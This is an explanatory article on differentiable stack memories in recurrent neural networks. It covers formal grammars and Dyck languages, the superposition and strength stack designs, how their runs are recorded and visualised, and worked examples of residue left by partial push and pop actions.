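# Interpreting neural networks with differentiable stacks and other external memories

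## Recurrent networks, stacks and formal grammars

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a vector summarising what it has read so far. Since the early 1990s, researchers have built versions with a separate memory, most often a stack, which is a list in which only the top item is accessible. A differentiable stack has operations smooth enough for gradients to pass through them, so ordinary training can teach the network when to push an item onto the stack and when to pop one off.

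People who study these systems borrow much of their vocabulary from formal language theory, which classifies sets of strings by the kind of machine that can recognise them. The theory lets a researcher choose a task that provably requires a stack, then compare the trained network with the textbook solution to that task.

### The network and its fixed-size state

At step t a simple recurrent network takes an input vector xₜ and its own previous hidden state hₜ₋₁, and computes a new hidden state and an output:

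hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

yₜ = f(V hₜ)

W, U and V are matrices of learned weights, b is a learned offset, tanh squashes each number into the range from −1 to 1, and f turns the result into a prediction. The network uses the same weights at every step. When the input is text or brackets, xₜ is usually a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the current symbol. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a popular variant that adds another vector carried from step to step (the cell state) and learned gates that control what enters it, stays in it and leaves it. In a network with an external memory, the controller is the neural network that reads the input and operates the memory.

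Without an external memory, everything the network retains about the past has to fit into these vectors. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) derives a lower bound on how many hidden units this takes. If each of d hidden units stores p bits, the state can take at most 2ᵖᵈ values. To close brackets of k types nested up to m deep, the network needs a separate state for each of the kᵐ possible sequences of m open brackets, because each calls for a different sequence of closing brackets. That gives 2ᵖᵈ ≥ kᵐ, or d ≥ (m log₂ k)/p. A network with fixed d and p therefore can't handle nesting beyond some depth, however long it is trained.

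The argument assumes finite precision. With unlimited precision, a single number can encode a whole stack, roughly by halving the number to push and doubling it to pop. Merrill (2021), in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, considers it unlikely that gradient descent would find such encodings, because a slight change in the weights ruins them. The argument also concerns unbounded depth, and people rarely nest clauses more than three deep. For depth three and 100,000 bracket types, Hewitt and colleagues explicitly construct an LSTM that needs only 150 hidden units. So an ordinary network can keep a small stack in its hidden state, in a form that is hard to see from outside.

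### Languages, grammars and machines

A formal language is a set of strings over some finite alphabet, and usually an infinite set. A grammar is a finite list of rules that generates exactly those strings. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, give the example of binary palindromes, with the rules

P → ε | 0 | 1 | 0P0 | 1P1

where ε is the empty string and the vertical bars separate alternatives. To generate 0110, start with P, rewrite it as 0P0, then as 01P10, and finally replace P with nothing. The left side of each rule is a single symbol, so the rule applies whatever stands around that symbol. Grammars of this form are context-free.

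In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky ranked grammars by the form of their rules. Each level of the ranking has a matching type of machine that reads a string and accepts or rejects it. All the machines have a finite set of internal states, but they differ in their additional memory.

| Machine | Extra memory | Example language | A string in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | None | Binary strings with an odd number of 1s | `11011001` |
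| Counter machine | Integers it can raise, lower and test for zero | aⁿbⁿ: some a's, then equally many b's | `aabb` |
| Pushdown automaton | A stack | Correctly nested round and square brackets | `([])` |
| Turing machine | A tape it can read and write anywhere | w#w: a string, a marker, the same string again | `001#001` |

A finite automaton that accepts strings with an odd number of 1s needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and each 1 switches it from one to the other. No finite automaton recognises aⁿbⁿ, because the number of a's to track has no limit. A counter machine can recognise it by adding one for each a and subtracting one for each b. On `aabb` its counter goes 1, 2, 1, 0, and it accepts because the count ends at zero and no a came after a b.

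Counter machines in this literature work in real time, meaning they update once per input symbol. This restriction is severe, because a machine with two counters and unlimited time is as powerful as a Turing machine (Merrill, 2020, *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata*).

Counters and stacks do not form a simple hierarchy either. Two counters can recognise aⁿbⁿcⁿ, but a single stack cannot, because checking the b's against the stored a's empties the stack and leaves nothing to check the c's against. A single stack also fails on w#w, because it returns w backwards. Emptying one stack into another restores the original order, and the multi-stack automata in *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* (2022) rely on this. A tape about as long as the input is enough for w#w. Harder sets, such as the descriptions of all Turing machines that eventually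 halt, require a full Turing machine with an unlimited tape.

### A pushdown automaton at work

The Dyck languages are the sets of correctly nested bracket strings. Dyck-1 has one kind of bracket, Dyck-2 has two, and so on. A pushdown automaton for Dyck-2 pushes every opening bracket. At a closing bracket it looks at the top of the stack, pops if the two match, and rejects if they do not. It accepts if the stack is empty at the end of the string. Here is its run on `([])`, with `$` marking the bottom of the stack:

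| Symbol read | Top of stack before | Action | Stack after, bottom to top |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | `$` | push | `$ (` |
| `[` | `(` | push | `$ ( [` |
| `]` | `[` | match, pop | `$ (` |
| `)` | `(` | match, pop | `$` |
| end of string | `$` | accept | `$` |

The automaton rejects the crossed string `([)]` at the third symbol, where it reads a round closing bracket but finds a square opening bracket on top of the stack.

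At every step, the stack holds exactly the brackets that are still open, in order. If a trained network has learned this algorithm, its stack should grow on opening brackets and shrink on closing ones, and its depth should match the current nesting depth.

Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved in 1963 that every context-free language can be built from some Dyck language, a set of balanced bracket strings, by keeping only the strings that a certain finite automaton accepts and then replacing each symbol with a fixed string. *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages* (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats the Dyck languages with two or more bracket types as the core of what makes a language hierarchical.

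### Why one counter handles Dyck-1 and no number of counters handles Dyck-2

A single counter is enough to recognize Dyck-1. It adds 1 for each opening bracket and subtracts 1 for each closing bracket, and the string is correctly nested if the count never drops below zero and ends at zero. Because Dyck-1 has only one kind of bracket, the counter needs to track only how many brackets are open.

With two kinds of bracket, the order matters. `([` must be closed by `])` and `[(` by `)]`, though both prefixes contain one bracket of each kind. A separate counter for each kind does not record this order. Two such counters accept every string in which the round brackets balance among themselves and the square brackets balance among themselves, including `([)]`, which Dyck-2 excludes. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019) calls this larger language a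 shuffle.

Adding counters does not fix this, as Merrill explains, again because the machine has too few configurations. Suppose a machine has a hundred internal states and two counters that change by at most one per step. After twenty symbols each counter lies between −20 and 20, so the machine has at most 41 × 41 × 100 = 168,100 configurations. But with two types of bracket there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, strings of twenty opening brackets, so at least two of them must leave the machine in the same configuration. If each is then followed by the closing brackets that fit one of them, the machine must accept both or reject both, and it is wrong about one. With more counters or larger steps, the failure still occurs on longer strings, because the number of configurations grows as a power of the string's length while the number of bracket sequences grows exponentially.

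This matters for neural networks because LSTMs are good at counting. When its weights grow very large, an LSTM behaves much like a counter machine, with the cell state holding the counts. Suzgun and colleagues trained LSTMs with three hidden units on 10,000 Dyck-1 strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 52 to 100 symbols. Nine of ten runs scored 100% and the other scored 99.98%. The best of ten LSTMs with four hidden units got 1.46% of the longer Dyck-2 strings right.

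The Dyck-2 figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the median LSTM got only about 36% of its own training strings right. These tiny networks failed to fit their training data, let alone generalize beyond it. The counting argument is the better reason to think that Dyck-2 needs something like a stack.

Some experimenters removed the last closing bracket from a Dyck-2 string and asked the network to supply it. Suzgun and colleagues observe that a separate counter for each kind of bracket solves this task perfectly, since only one kind is still open by then. A perfect score is therefore not evidence that the network uses a stack.

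### Deterministic and nondeterministic context-free languages

A pushdown automaton is deterministic if it never has more than one possible move. A nondeterministic one may have several, and it accepts a string if any sequence of choices leads to acceptance. Deterministic and nondeterministic finite automata recognise the same class of languages, but nondeterministic pushdown automata recognise all the context-free languages, while deterministic ones recognise only some of them.

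Reversal is the standard illustration, and *Learning Context-Free Languages with Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* (2020) includes both marked and unmarked reversal among its tasks. In marked reversal, w#wᴿ, a marker separates a string from its mirror image, as in `001#100`. A deterministic machine pushes symbols until it reads the marker, then pops them. Unmarked reversal, wwᴿ, drops the marker, as in `001100`. After reading `00`, the machine might be at the end of a complete string or a third of the way through `001100`. Recognizing the language therefore requires a nondeterministic machine, which can guess where the middle is.

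Natural language has the same difficulty. In *Nondeterministic Stacks in Neural Networks*, DuSell (2023) gives the example "Mary saw a man in the park with a telescope", where the telescope may belong to Mary, the man or the park. Most proposed differentiable stacks follow essentially one analysis at a time. Marked reversal has a deterministic algorithm that researchers can look for in such a network, but unmarked reversal has none, so even a tidy pattern of pushes and pops on that task is at best part of a solution.

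### Three ways to set the task

A formal language does not by itself determine what a network should output, and experimenters have used three set-ups.

Recognition is the task closest to the theory, since the network reads a whole string and then accepts or rejects it. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) compute a probability of acceptance from the last hidden state and accept the string if that probability is at least one half. Training a recognizer requires strings outside the language as well as inside it, and random strings are often too easy to reject. Half of their negative examples therefore start from corrupted copies of valid strings, usually with only a few symbols changed. The training signal is also only one bit per string, given at the last step.

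Prediction gives the network feedback at every step. In language modelling, the network assigns probabilities to the next symbol and trains only on valid strings. In a stricter version, it must predict the full set of symbols that could legally come next. After `([` in Dyck-2, that set contains both opening brackets and `]`. In the shuffle language it also contains `)`, so the targets distinguish the two languages even on a string that belongs to both. Suzgun and colleagues trained their networks on this stricter task and counted a string as accepted only if every predicted set was correct. The drawback is that the targets contain information about strings outside the training data.

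In transduction, the network turns one string into another, such as its reverse. Delétang and colleagues chose this set-up because no general method exists for constructing a sufficient finite set of negative examples. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks and tested length generalisation by using inputs longer than any in training. Only the networks with a stack or a tape generalised on the tasks that require one.

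Butoi and colleagues object that Chomsky's hierarchy classifies recognisers, so experiments on transduction are evidence about a different and less well understood hierarchy of functions. The choice between recognition and transduction may also affect results. Both studies tested a language that is in effect the set of binary strings that begin and end with the same symbol. Delétang's group found that recurrent networks excelled on it and transformers struggled, while Butoi's group found the reverse. Butoi's group also used dropout and more layers, so the type of task may not fully explain the difference, but it would be unwise to assume that a result from one type holds for the other.

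### What the extra memory offers an observer

An ordinary hidden state is a list of numbers, and nothing in the architecture indicates which of them, if any, encode an open bracket. With a stack, the designers fix what push and pop do. An observer can record the actions, memory contents, hidden state and output at every step of a run, then compare this record with the steps of a pushdown automaton. In *Context-Free Transductions with Neural Stacks*, Hao, Merrill and colleagues (2018) suggest that the stack's contents could reveal hierarchical patterns the network has found in its training data. A workshop report, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019), also lists the ease of visualising how the network uses the stack among the design's attractions. The stack can reveal these patterns only if the network keeps the relevant information there, which training does not guarantee.

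Most of the networks in this literature are small. Those that Suzgun's group trained to count had fewer than ten hidden units, and those of Butoi's group had about 64,000 parameters. Today's large language models are mostly transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to relate the positions in a text to one another and have no stack of this kind. Researchers have also added stacks to transformers. DuSell and Cotterell did so in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) for tasks such as turning statements into questions. They used 100,000 training examples per task, with sentences from a simple artificial grammar with a small vocabulary.

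## How a differentiable stack works and what can be recorded from it

The smooth operations that make a differentiable stack trainable also let it enter states that no pushdown automaton can, such as half pushed and half popped. Anyone reading a record of a run has to interpret these states.

### Why a hard push or pop blocks the gradient

Gradient descent calculates how much the loss, a number measuring the network's error, would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This works only if small changes in the weights produce small changes in the loss.

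Suppose a controller gives push a score of 2.0 and pop a score of 1.9, and the stack carries out whichever action scores higher. If the push score rises to 2.01, the stack still pushes, so the output and the loss stay the same and the gradient is zero. A small change matters only at a tie, where the stack's contents jump from one configuration to another and the gradient is undefined. Even if popping would have been the right action, the gradient provides no signal to raise pop's score. *Why Are Parsing Actions for Understanding Message Hierarchies Not Random?* (Kato, Ueda and Miyao, 2025) gives this as the main reason stacks are hard to build into neural networks.

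One way around the problem is to keep the hard operations and train by reinforcement learning, which samples actions and rewards those that turn out well. But each run tries only one sequence of actions, and with three actions to choose from at each symbol, a string of 50 symbols has 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, possible sequences. DuSell points out that an action can receive credit only if it had some weight in the run.

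The other way is to give every action some weight at every step, as differentiable stacks do. DuSell also requires that the stack run efficiently on graphics processors.

The stack and the controller work in a loop. At each step t, the controller receives its usual inputs and the read vector that the stack returned at step t − 1. Its new hidden state determines the network's output, the weights of the stack actions, and the vector to push. The stack then carries out the actions and returns a new read vector.

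Because of this order of events, the output at step t depends on the stack as it stood after step t − 1, before the current symbol affected it. This delay matters when reading a record. DuSell and Cotterell suspect that it makes simple parsing tasks unnecessarily hard to learn. They tried connecting the new read vector directly to the output in recurrent networks, with mixed results. Without such a connection, the controller has to compute the current symbol's effect in its hidden state.

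### The superposition stack

Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, let the stack push, pop and do nothing (no-op) all at once, in proportions that the controller sets. The controller turns its hidden state hₜ into three scores, using a matrix of learned weights A, and a softmax turns the scores into action probabilities:

(aₜ[push], aₜ[pop], aₜ[no-op]) = softmax(A hₜ)

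The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the three probabilities are positive and sum to one. The stack uses them as mixing weights and never samples an action from them.

Write cₜ[i] for the content of cell i after step t, with cell 0 at the top, and vₜ for the value to be pushed. The top cell becomes

cₜ[0] = aₜ[push] · vₜ + aₜ[pop] · cₜ₋₁[1] + aₜ[no-op] · cₜ₋₁[0]

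and every cell below it, for i ≥ 1, becomes

cₜ[i] = aₜ[push] · cₜ₋₁[i−1] + aₜ[pop] · cₜ₋₁[i+1] + aₜ[no-op] · cₜ₋₁[i]

The formulas compute each cell of the new stack as a weighted average of what that cell would hold after a push, a pop, and a no-op. A push moves everything down one cell and puts vₜ on top, a pop moves everything up one cell, and a no-op leaves everything where it was. If one of the weights is exactly 1, the formulas reduce to an ordinary stack.

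For example, a stack might hold 0.8, 0.3 and 0 from the top down, and the controller might assign weights of 0.7 to pushing the value 1, 0.1 to popping and 0.2 to no-op. The new top cell is 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.89. The cell below it is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and the third is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

The gradient now exists everywhere. Differentiating the top cell with respect to the score for push gives aₜ[push] · (vₜ − cₜ[0]), which is 0.7 × 0.11 = 0.077 in the example, so training raises the push score if a larger number on top would have reduced the loss. The gradient fades towards zero as the push weight approaches 1, because the top cell then approaches vₜ, and also as the push weight approaches 0. Action weights near 0 or 1 make a stack easy to read, but further training can hardly change them.

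How close the largest weight gets to 1 depends on the gap between the action scores. With only two actions, a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, gives a weight of 0.9, and a gap of about 4.6 gives 0.99. No finite gap gives a weight of exactly 1, so every wrong action is always partly applied. Dividing the scores by a temperature below 1 widens the gaps. For example, a temperature of one half turns a weight of 0.9 into about 0.988. Suzgun and colleagues tried variable temperatures to make stack operations sharper but found no general improvement in performance.

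Published versions differ in ways that affect the recorded data. Joulin and Mikolov store a single number in each cell and run several stacks side by side, each with its own actions. Their controller reads the top two cells, which should help with the lag, since the second cell holds what a pop would bring to the top. DuSell uses one stack of vectors, which amounts to several one-number stacks that always push and pop together. This stack returns only its top cell. Suzgun's group drops the no-op and keeps push and pop. Empty cells hold −1 in Joulin and Mikolov's design and 0 in DuSell's.

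In *StackTrans*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) place superposition stacks between the layers of transformer language models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters. They found that reading only the top cell could make training unstable, so their read vector is a weighted sum over the whole stack and can't be treated as a copy of the top item. They also keep a mask, a second list of numbers that is updated in the same way as the cells except that every push inserts a 1. The mask therefore tracks how far each cell is in use, regardless of its contents.

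### The strength stack

Grefenstette, Hermann and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Transduce with Unbounded Memory*, took a different approach, inspired by a 1990s neural pushdown automaton whose stack symbols have continuous lengths. Their stack gives each vector a strength. Pops reduce the strength, but the vector itself never changes after it is pushed. DuSell compares the items to layers of a cake, each with its own thickness.

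At every step the controller supplies a vector vₜ, a pop strength uₜ and a push strength dₜ. Both strengths lie between 0 and 1, but they don't have to sum to 1 because a separate function computes each. The stack then pops, pushes and reads, in that order.

The pop works from the top down. It removes strength from the top item until either the pop strength or the item's strength runs out, and any pop strength left over goes to the next item. With sₜ[i] for the strength of the vector pushed at step i, so that higher numbers are nearer the top, every item already on the stack (i < t) changes to

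sₜ[i] = max(0, sₜ₋₁[i] − max(0, uₜ − (sₜ₋₁[i+1] + … + sₜ₋₁[t−1])))

The sum in the inner brackets is the total strength above item i. If it is at least uₜ, the pop removes strength only from the items above. Otherwise item i loses the remainder of uₜ, but its strength never falls below zero.

The push adds the new vector at the top with strength dₜ:

sₜ[t] = dₜ

The read takes a slice with a total strength of 1 off the top, without removing it:

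rₜ = Σᵢ min(sₜ[i], max(0, 1 − (sₜ[i+1] + … + sₜ[t]))) · vᵢ

Suppose the stack holds a vector **a** with strength 0.9 and, above it, **b** with strength 0.4. A pop of strength 0.6 removes all of **b** and reduces the strength of **a** by 0.2, to 0.7. The controller then pushes **c** with strength 0.8. The read takes a total strength of 1 from the top of the stack down, so it returns 0.8**c** + 0.2**a**. If the stack's total strength is below 1, the read returns a correspondingly smaller vector.

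Gradients also pass through this stack, but less reliably. The pop strength has a gradient only if the pop reaches an item and leaves some of it behind. A pop that empties the stack has none, since popping slightly harder would make no difference. Grefenstette and colleagues found that their networks' success depended heavily on the random starting weights, and they traced this to the missing gradient. A controller that starts out popping more than it pushes clears each vector a step after storing it, so training gets little signal that keeping the vector would have helped. They therefore started the bias for popping at −1, which on its own gives a pop strength of about 0.27. With this change, the networks showed the intended behaviour on short copying tasks from every random start they tested.

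The original design can pop at most one unit per step. Merrill, Khazan and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Syntactic Representations in Neural Stacks*, allow strengths of up to 4. Their controller produces a probability for each whole number from 0 to 4, and the stack uses the average. A record should include the probabilities as well as the average, because a pop strength of 1 could come from a controller that puts all its weight on 1 or from one that splits its weight evenly between 0 and 2.

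### How the two stacks blur

Both stacks blur when the controller's actions are partial, but the blur appears in different places. Suppose a stack has **a** on top of **b**, both fully present, and the controller gives a weight of one half each to pushing **c** and popping.

In the superposition stack, a push would leave **c**, **a**, **b** from the top down, and a pop would leave only **b**. Averaging the two results puts ½**c** + ½**b** in the top cell, ½**a** in the second and ½**b** in the third. The top cell now contains a vector that the controller never pushed, and **b** appears in both the top and third cells.

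In the strength stack, a pop of 0.5 halves the strength of **a**, and a push of 0.5 puts **c** above it. The three vectors stay as the controller pushed them, with strengths of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Only the read blends them, returning ½**c** + ½**a**. So after the same half pop and half push, the older vector in the result is **a** for the strength stack and **b** for the superposition stack.

Grefenstette's group criticised the superposition stack for this mixing across levels, arguing that it compresses the stored information and so loses the unlimited memory of a true stack. Merrill's group avoided superimposing stack states partly because this might make the network harder to interpret. Both objections matter when the actions are uncertain, but much less when one action has nearly all the weight, because very little mixing then occurs.

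The mixing also hinders an observer less than it hinders the controller, which receives only the blended result. Every cell is a sum of pushed vectors with coefficients that depend only on the action probabilities. An observer who has recorded those probabilities can replay the actions and calculate how much of each pushed vector a cell contains.

### What one run yields

For a run of n steps, with an alphabet of D symbols, a hidden state of H numbers, stack vectors of m numbers and a superposition stack of K cells, a full record consists of these arrays:

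| Quantity | Superposition stack | Strength stack |
|---|---|---|
| Input symbols | n × D | n × D |
| Hidden states | n × H | n × H |
| Actions | n × 3 probabilities, or n × 2 without no-op | n × 2 strengths (pop and push) |
| Pushed vectors | n × m | n × m |
| Memory | n × K × m cell values | n × n strengths, about half of them always zero |
| Read vectors | n × m | n × m |
| Outputs | n × D | n × D |

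An LSTM controller also has a cell state to record, usually another n × H numbers. A network with several stacks has separate actions, pushed values and memory for each stack.

The recorded arrays differ greatly in size. In the networks of Delétang and colleagues, the stack controllers had 256 hidden units, and the stacks had 128 cells of 8 numbers each during training. Reversing a string of 40 symbols takes 80 steps, 40 to read it and 40 to write the answer. The record of that run contains 81,920 memory values and 20,480 hidden values, but only 240 action probabilities. Most analyses start from the action probabilities because the design fixes their meaning in advance.

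The strength stack gives a more compact record because its vectors never change. An observer needs to store each vector only once, and at each step the strength of every item pushed so far. Merrill's group used 16-number vectors, so a 30-word sentence produces 480 numbers for the vectors and 465 for the strengths.

Neither kind of stack has learned weights of its own. The starting state, the actions and the pushed vectors fully determine its contents, so the memory array adds no independent information about what the network computed. The array is still worth saving because it is much easier to read than a long list of partial pushes and pops. It can also be used to check the recording, since replaying the recorded actions through the stack equations should reproduce the recorded cells.

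The hidden state is a second memory alongside the stack, and a record of only the stack's actions and cells omits it. In their experiments on counting and memorising, Joulin and Mikolov zeroed the weights that carry the hidden state from one step to the next, so information about the past could pass only through the stack. Most other experimenters keep those weights. A correct output in such a network might depend entirely on the hidden state, even if the stack looks orderly.

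Because of the lag, an observer should compare the output at step t with the read vector from step t − 1, which is the memory that output could have depended on. On a bracket task, comparing entries with the same step number can make a network appear to predict from a stack that already reflects the bracket it has just read.

### How researchers display a run

Researchers usually plot a run as two panels, with time going from left to right. The upper panel shows the probability of each action at each step. The lower panel is a grid with one column per step and one row per cell, coloured by the cell's content. In an orderly run on a task that needs a stack, the coloured region grows while the network pushes and shrinks while it pops. Delétang's group puts the top of the stack in the lowest row of the grid, so the newest item always appears there and the coloured region grows upwards.

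Colour can represent only one number per cell, which is enough if each cell holds one number. Suzgun's group used one-number cells in most of its networks for this reason, and plotted the strengths of the memory operations beside the values in memory. Joulin and Mikolov printed a table with one row per symbol, giving the network's prediction, the action on each stack and the value on top of each stack. They ran the network with rounded actions to produce the table, so it contains no partial pushes and describes a slightly different network from the one that gradient descent trained.

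When each cell holds a vector of 8 or 16 numbers, some method is needed to reduce the vector to a single number. Delétang's group used principal component analysis (PCA) and coloured each cell by its value on the first principal component.

PCA looks for the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Given N vectors x₁, …, x_N with mean x̄, the first principal component is the vector w of length 1 that maximises

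(1/N) Σᵢ (w · (xᵢ − x̄))²

which is the variance of the vectors' positions along w. Each vector then gets a single score, w · (xᵢ − x̄), and the plot translates scores into colours. The second component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on until there are as many components as numbers in a vector. Keeping them all loses nothing. Keeping only the first discards every difference between vectors that lies at right angles to w.

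PCA measures how much vectors vary, not how the controller uses the variation, so it can discard information the network relies on. Suppose the cells of a trained network contain four equally common vectors, (1, 0.2), (1, −0.2), (−1, 0.2) and (−1, −0.2), and the second number encodes whether a bracket is round or square. The variance is 1 along the first number and 0.04 along the second, so the first principal component is the first number, which accounts for 1/1.04, or 96%, of the total variance. The plot then shows only two colours for the four vectors, and round and square brackets look identical. The controller may still distinguish them easily if it has a large weight on the second number.

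In a superposition stack, a cell's colour can also mislead by matching the colour of a vector that the controller never stored there. PCA scores are linear, so a cell that is half one vector and half another gets a score halfway between theirs, which may be the same as a third vector's score.

The colours also depend on choices in the analysis. If the calculation includes all the unused cells of a large stack, the main difference it finds may be between used and unused cells, which leaves little of the colour range for differences among the stored items. The sign of w is arbitrary, so two runs analysed separately may use opposite colours for the same content. Fitting one set of components to many runs avoids this. Reporting the first component's share of the variance gives readers some idea of how much the colours leave out, but even a high share, such as the 96% in the example, doesn't guarantee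 that nothing important is missing.

### A worked example with `(())`

A run of the smallest superposition stack can look right in one panel and slightly wrong in the other. The stack follows the form Suzgun's group used, with one number per cell, only push and pop, and empty cells at 0. An opening bracket pushes the value 1 with weight 0.9 and pops with weight 0.1. A closing bracket pops with weight 0.9 and pushes the value 0 with weight 0.1. These weights are fixed by hand, so no controller reacts to the results.

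After the first bracket, the top cell holds 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. At the second, another 0.9 arrives on top, and the old top moves down with weight 0.9, giving 0.81. At the first closing bracket, the pop brings 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 back up to the top, while the unwanted push moves a tenth of every cell downwards. The full run is:

| Read so far | Larger action | Top cell | Second cell | Third cell | Fourth cell |
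|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | push | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `((` | push | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| `(()` | pop | 0.729 | 0.09 | 0.081 | 0 |
| `(())` | pop | 0.081 | 0.1458 | 0.009 | 0.0081 |

The column of actions matches what a pushdown automaton would do: push, push, pop, pop. The automaton's stack would now be empty, but the differentiable stack has 0.081 in its top cell and about 0.146 in the next.

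DuSell and Cotterell describe the reading of a superposition stack as an average over every possible sequence of hard actions, with each sequence weighted by the product of its actions' weights. The intended sequence here has a weight of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The residue comes from sequences with at least one wrong move, which make up the remaining weight, about a third of the total.

A 1 can be on top at the end only if the second step pushed its bracket, the third step pushed a 0 where it should have popped, and the fourth step popped that 0, uncovering the second bracket. This sequence has a weight of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081, whatever happened at the first step. The second cell has a larger residue because a bracket can end up there in two ways. If both opening brackets were pushed, a wrong push at either closing bracket and a correct pop at the other leave the first opening bracket one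 cell below the top. Each way has a weight of 0.0729, for a total of 0.1458.

The top cell holds at least 0.729 whenever a bracket is open and 0.081 when none is, so a controller that treated anything below 0.5 as empty would handle this string correctly, but one that needed a value of exactly 0 would not. If a third closing bracket followed, making the string invalid, the pop would raise the top cell from 0.081 to 0.131 because the cell below holds a larger value. The stack would then look slightly fuller than before, even though it had nothing left to pop.

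With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the same string leaves much less behind:

| Weight of the intended action | Top cell after `(())` | Second cell after `(())` |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.1458 |
| 0.99 | 0.0098 | 0.0194 |

If p is the weight of the intended action, the top cell ends at p²(1 − p) and the second at 2p³(1 − p). Both are nearly proportional to 1 − p when p is close to 1, so raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the residue to roughly an eighth. The residue never reaches zero, because a softmax never gives a weight of exactly 1, and such imprecisions can add up on long strings. A plot of the actions would barely distinguish the two runs, since weights of 0.9 and 0.99 look much alike as bars or colours.

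The value chosen for an empty cell affects how visible the problem is. Here an empty cell and a pushed 0 are the same number, so the record doesn't distinguish a used cell from an unused one. If empty cells held −1, as they do in Joulin and Mikolov's design, the run with weights of 0.9 would end with −0.738 on top, clearly different from the −1 of an empty stack. The mask used by Zhang's group would also reveal the problem. For the same run, its final values are 0.181, 0.156, 0.009 and 0.008, which sum to about 0.35. The stack is therefore on average about a third of an item deep when it should be empty.

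The strength stack handles the same partial pushes and pops differently. Suppose an opening bracket pops with strength 0.1 and then pushes 1 with strength 0.9, while a closing bracket pops with strength 0.9 and then pushes 0 with strength 0.1. After `((`, the first 1 has strength 0.8 and the second has strength 0.9. The first closing bracket removes the second 1 completely and adds a 0 with strength 0.1. The second closing bracket uses 0.1 of its pop to remove that 0 and the remaining 0.8 to remove the first 1. It then pushes a new 0 with strength 0.1, which is the only entry left on the stack, so the read returns 0.

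The stack ends up empty only if the pops are strong enough to remove everything the pushes left. If the closing brackets popped with strength 0.8, the first bracket would remain with strength 0.2 and the read would return 0.2. The bracket's stored value would still be 1, so the record would show which bracket remained and at what strength.

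## Controller states and stack actions in networks that learned the task

The worked example with `(())` used action weights set by hand. A controller learns to choose these weights during training, and its method may differ from the textbook one even if it gets every answer right.

### A printed run on aⁿb²ⁿ

Joulin and Mikolov trained networks on strings such as `aabbbb`, with twice as many b's as a's. The network read a continuous stream of these strings, with no markers between them, and predicted each next symbol. It can't predict when the first b will come. After the first b, every symbol is predictable, up to and including the a that opens the next string. Only these predictable symbols counted towards the score.

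Training used values of n below 20, and the test covered every n up to 60. The score is the percentage of these values for which the network got all the predictable symbols right, so a network that only memorised the training strings would score about a third. An ordinary recurrent network scored 23.3%, an LSTM 75%, and a network with ten stacks 100%.

A pushdown automaton can push two items for each a and pop one for each b. Joulin and Mikolov's stacks take at most one push per step, so their network needed another method. They show a run of a smaller network, with two stacks and 20 hidden units, on a string with n = 6. According to their caption, both stacks push on every a. On each b, the first stack pops, and the second pushes if the first still holds something and pops otherwise.

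The printed rows don't quite match this description. The first stack still pushes in the row for the first b, and the second stack pops in the row for the first a.

The likeliest explanation is that each row gives the action from the previous step and the stack values it left behind, which are the values the controller reads at the current symbol. This network has no memory outside its stacks, because Joulin and Mikolov zeroed the weights between successive hidden states. Its actions can therefore depend only on the current symbol and the two top values. Taken as printed, the table would have the controller read a b with 0.52 and 0.97 on top and push onto the first stack, then read another b with 0.57 and 0.97 on top and pop. Such a small difference is unlikely to reverse the action. Moving the actions up one row removes the problem and makes them fit the caption much better:

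| Symbol read | Top of first stack | Top of second stack | Action on first | Action on second | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| last b of previous string | empty | 0.53 | push | pop | a |
| 1st a | 0.01 | 0.97 | push | push | a |
| 6th a | 0.52 | 0.97 | push | push | a |
| 1st b | 0.57 | 0.97 | pop | push | b |
| 2nd b | 0.52 | 0.56 | pop | push | b |
| 6th b | 0.18 | 0.00 | pop | push | b |
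| 7th b | 0.01 | 0.00 | pop | pop | b |
| 11th b | empty | 0.01 | pop | pop | b |
| 12th b | empty | 0.56 | (table ends) | (table ends) | a |

At each of the first six b's, the controller takes an item off the first stack and puts one on the second. Over the remaining b's, it removes items from the second stack. The item pushed at the first b has the value 0.56, and the five above it have values close to zero, so 0.56 returns to the top exactly when the string should end. The controller then predicts an a.

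The network also pushes an extra item, 0.01, onto the first stack at the end of the previous string, which the caption omits. This item works as a bottom marker, since the controller starts popping the second stack when it reads 0.01, one step before the first stack is empty. The caption also omits that the second stack never empties. The six items pushed for the six a's stay underneath the 0.56, so every string leaves n items behind. They don't affect the controller, which reads only the top, but because of them the depth of that stack doesn't give the current count.

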